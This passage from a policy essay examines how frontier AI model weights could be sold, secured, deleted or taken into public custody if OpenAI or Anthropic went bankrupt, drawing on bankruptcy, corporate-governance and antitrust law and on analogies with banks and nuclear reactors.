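| OpenAI | Amazon | Cloud and chip supplier, seller, planned investor | None publicly known |
| OpenAI | Google | Cloud supplier | None publicly known |
| Anthropic | Amazon | Cloud supplier, seller, shareholder, lender | None publicly known |
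| Anthropic | Google | Cloud and chip supplier, seller, shareholder | None publicly known |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Cloud supplier, seller, shareholder | None publicly known |

Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that in February Amazon became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents, and planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. A 2025 arrangement with Google also lets OpenAI run its services on Google's cloud.

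Owning shares gives none of these companies a claim to the model files. Shareholders are last in line in a bankruptcy, after every creditor. The cloud companies would have more influence as creditors. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity:

$114.5 billion + $110 billion + $44.9 billion = $269.4 billion

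Anthropic could reject these contracts in bankruptcy, and the cloud companies would then claim damages. They would probably recover less than the full amount, because they could rent the computers to others, but they could still be the largest creditors. They would also be among the few companies able to buy the weights, and they already compete with Anthropic. A judge would have to watch for a creditor that opposed rival bids to get the weights cheaply.

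### What happened at OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's leadership crisis is the best evidence of how quickly a laboratory's staff could move. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened in a letter to follow them, and said Microsoft had promised a job to every employee who wanted one.

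Microsoft already had the other things the team needed. OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers, and Nadella told interviewers that Microsoft had the rights to continue the work itself if OpenAI disappeared. Microsoft wouldn't have had to buy the company or take any files from its offices. The offer Microsoft put together in one weekend would have left OpenAI still owning its weights but with hardly anyone to develop them.

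OpenAI's board also reportedly asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies. He declined. If he had agreed, a few days of emergency talks could have put OpenAI's weights under its main competitor's control.

The move to Microsoft never happened, because OpenAI reinstated Altman within five days. Signing a letter is easier than changing jobs, and many employees may have signed to get Altman back. They also had a financial reason to save the company, as OpenAI was preparing to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Employees of a bankrupt company have much less to lose by leaving.

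A repeat would be harder to organise in some ways, because OpenAI now has thousands of employees and uses several cloud companies, so no single partner has all the computing it needs. But the legal obstacles remain low. A bankruptcy court can't make engineers stay, and California, where both companies are based, doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Disney hired most of Character.AI's staff before the bankruptcy began. A court could easily spend weeks arranging a sale of OpenAI's weights while the people who understood them started work elsewhere.

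### Would the companies' own rules bind creditors?

In their letter, OpenAI's employees claimed that the board had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." The board could consider this because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, and its duty was to humanity rather than to investors. Both OpenAI and Anthropic still have unusual rules of this kind, which could influence who gets the weights.

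OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. That help could plausibly include sharing weights. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. But the trigger is a competitor's progress, not OpenAI's insolvency, and the charter is a public statement rather than an enforceable contract.

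If OpenAI couldn't pay its debts and gave its weights to a safer project, creditors could challenge the gift as a fraudulent transfer. The board would have much more freedom while the company was still solvent. It could then license the models to such a project, or accept a somewhat lower price from a buyer it trusted.

OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation that runs the business. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. According to a Lawfare article published before the change, the restructuring depended on the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to decide whether it fitted OpenAI's legal mission. They allowed it in return for commitments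 on safety and oversight, including that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions.

The Bankruptcy Code protects nonprofits more than ordinary companies. Creditors can't force a nonprofit into bankruptcy, and if it files voluntarily, it can transfer property only as state nonprofit law allows. A state attorney general can use that law to stop a sale that violates the charity's purpose. These protections apply only if the bankrupt organisation is itself a nonprofit, so they wouldn't cover a sale of the weights if OpenAI Group, a for-profit company, owned them and filed for bankruptcy. The attorneys general could still object based on their 2025 agreements, although a buyer would argue that it took the weights free of those agreements.

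Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove the majority of directors. The seven founders together have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

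The Trust's power over the weights is therefore indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself. Presumably it can't choose a buyer either, but it can choose directors who would make those decisions. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Anthropic has planned for an outsider gaining the Trust's special shares. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that directors would still have to follow the company's provisions on its public purpose.

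Neither a public benefit purpose nor Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would make creditors accept a lower price for the weights. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with large enough stakes can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose, so customers and the public could not. The Trust could usually keep electing directors for a while in Chapter 11, because shareholders don't automatically lose their votes, but those directors would then have a duty to creditors too. If the case moved to Chapter 7, a trustee would take over and the elections would no longer matter.

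A reorganisation could remove the Trust. When a bankrupt company can't pay its creditors in full, its plan typically cancels the old shares and gives new ones to creditors. The Bankruptcy Code also requires the reorganised company to ban new non-voting shares and to distribute voting power appropriately among classes of shares. Creditors could argue that a trust with no financial stake shouldn't choose most of the board. The Trust could reply that the Code also requires judges to consider public policy when they approve how a company selects directors. No known case involves a body like the Trust, but the creditors seem to have the better argument.

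A laboratory could bind creditors more effectively by changing who owns the weights before it gets into trouble. Property companies often put a building in a separate company with no other business or debts, so that the parent's bankruptcy doesn't automatically include it. A laboratory could put its weights in a company controlled by independent trustees and license them back. Creditors of the main business would then have no direct claim to the weights. Lenders would charge more or demand a guarantee from the separate company, and a guarantee would defeat the purpose by giving them a claim against the company that owns the weights. A court could also reverse the transfer if the laboratory made it when already close to insolvency.

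### Who could afford to buy the weights?

A secret frontier model from OpenAI or Anthropic could cost tens of billions of dollars, and few companies could pay that and run the model. The obvious candidates are Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Most of them are competitors, suppliers or both, so almost any plausible sale would raise competition concerns.

US law shortens the usual 30-day wait for merger review to 15 days when a company sells assets in bankruptcy, but antitrust agencies can extend the wait by asking for more information. A buyer could argue that the laboratory would otherwise leave the market. The agencies accept this argument only if the laboratory has looked seriously for a buyer that would harm competition less.

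A long review of the sale would reduce the price. If open models remain about four months behind the best closed ones, they could match the failed company's model before a six-month review ended. A judge would therefore be under pressure to approve the quickest sale, probably to a large company already running the model on its computers.

### Plans for an orderly failure

Public proposals on frontier AI mostly concern companies that are operating normally. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a national safety framework, a stronger federal testing centre and a wider government plan for AI threats. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic has proposed a system like aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail tests, while OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a release.

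Even a power to block releases wouldn't settle who may own the weights or who guards them during a bankruptcy. Detailed proposals on this are hard to find, so most of the options below are drawn by analogy from other industries and lack well-known advocates in the AI debate.

The largest US banks must write living wills, which are plans for their own failure. Regulators review them and can restrict a bank whose plan isn't credible. An AI company could write a similar plan listing every copy of its weights, the people with access, the contracts that would survive, the staff who must stay and the order in which to switch off systems. The plan would cost little compared with training a model and would be very useful to a trustee.

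Experience with banks suggests that a living will would help only modestly if an AI developer failed. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first one in December 2022 and failed three months later, and regulators still needed more than two weeks to find a buyer for most of the business. They could find one because the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had the power to take over the bank immediately and an insurance fund to pay for it. No US agency has similar powers over an AI developer, and even a bank's living will doesn't bind a bankruptcy judge. A list of every copy of the weights would also be valuable to thieves, so the laboratory would have to guard it almost as carefully as the weights themselves.

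**Approved buyers.** Nobody can take over the licence for a US nuclear reactor without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's consent, even in a bankruptcy. A similar law for AI could require an agency to approve anyone who acquires a frontier model's weights. The agency could check possible buyers in advance to avoid a long delay. It would look at their security, safety staff and ability to run the model.

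Restricting sales to an approved list of buyers would close much of the gap left by state laws whose requirements don't carry over to a model's new owner. Creditors would bear the cost, because fewer bidders usually means a lower price. Lenders would expect this and charge laboratories more from the start. The main objection is that the list would probably consist of today's largest technology companies, so the rule could leave even fewer companies in control of the most capable models.

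**Public custody.** The government could take the weights and store them, perhaps at a national laboratory with experience of protecting nuclear secrets. Storage would be cheap, but the government would probably have to pay creditors the weights' fair value, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. For a model near the frontier, that could be billions of dollars, even though the government might never use the weights.

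Many people would worry more about the government using the weights. A government that owned a frontier model could use it for surveillance or cyberattacks, and no private company would be able to refuse. One safeguard would be to encrypt the weights and split the key among, say, five institutions, so that any three could unlock them together. Mowshowitz's idea that Anthropic should name a successor to look after its old models is the closest published suggestion. A private custodian would avoid giving the government sole control.

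**Funded security.** Reactor owners must also set aside money to dismantle their plants safely, so that the public doesn't have to pay if they go bankrupt. A laboratory could put money in a separate trust to pay for guards, monitoring and key engineers during a closure. Suppose it needed 60 people for six months at $1 million a year each:

60 × $1 million × 0.5 = $30 million

OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, or about $123 million a day, so $30 million is about six hours' worth. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, the laboratory could easily pay it while it was healthy. But money in a trust can't guarantee that good security engineers will turn down other jobs, and six months may not be enough. The trust would still be one of the cheapest ways to reduce the risk of theft, and it wouldn't require anyone to agree on who should own the model.

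**Supervised deletion.** A court could order the company to destroy its weights while independent experts watched. Creditors would lose whatever the model was worth, and the experts couldn't prove that no copy remained. Microsoft would still have a lawful copy of OpenAI's released models, and deleting Anthropic's weights would conflict with that company's promise to preserve them.

Deleting the weights makes more sense for a small number of internal models, such as versions without trained refusals or versions that researchers have deliberately made dangerous. Fewer people have copies of these, and a responsible buyer has less use for them. Researchers might object to losing evidence about how dangerous behaviour arises, but the company could keep the test results.

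### Should the government rescue a laboratory?

The debate about government support began before either company was in trouble. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government might guarantee the debt the company needed for data centres. She quickly withdrew the remark, according to Cafetech in English's *Has OpenAI become too big to fail?*. Altman said that OpenAI didn't want guarantees and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad business decisions.

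Supporters of a rescue could argue that the damage would reach far beyond one company. AI Fire, a newsletter, claims that banks and private lenders have put about $900 billion into AI infrastructure, much of which depends on laboratories continuing to buy computing power. That estimate is rough, but data centres built for one or two huge customers could lose a lot of value if a customer disappeared. A government might also fear losing the weights and researchers to another country.

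In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht compares OpenAI's ambitions with the British East India Company, which Britain rescued in the 1770s because the empire depended on it. He warns that AI developers who exaggerate how indispensable they are could undermine broader support for pro-AI policy. The prospect of a rescue also makes failure more likely, because investors who expect one will lend more cheaply to a laboratory that takes large risks.

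An AI company's weights can move to a new owner even if the company isn't rescued and its shareholders lose their money. General Motors' assets changed hands this way in 2009. The US government financed GM's bankruptcy, a new company bought the useful factories and brands through a section 363 sale, and the old shares became worthless. The sale closed 40 days after the bankruptcy filing. At this year's rate, OpenAI would spend about $4.9 billion in 40 days, or less if it stopped training new models.

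A lender that finances a company in bankruptcy can set conditions on the loan. If the government were the lender, it could require the laboratory to keep its security staff, take dangerous internal models offline and sell only to a buyer with a credible safety plan. This would give officials more influence over the weights than any current AI law does, without a new agency. They would need to have the conditions ready before the laboratory failed, since the staff could start leaving within a weekend. The loan could also be expensive. The US government lost more than $10 billion on GM, and AI models can become outdated within months, much faster than a carmaker's factories.
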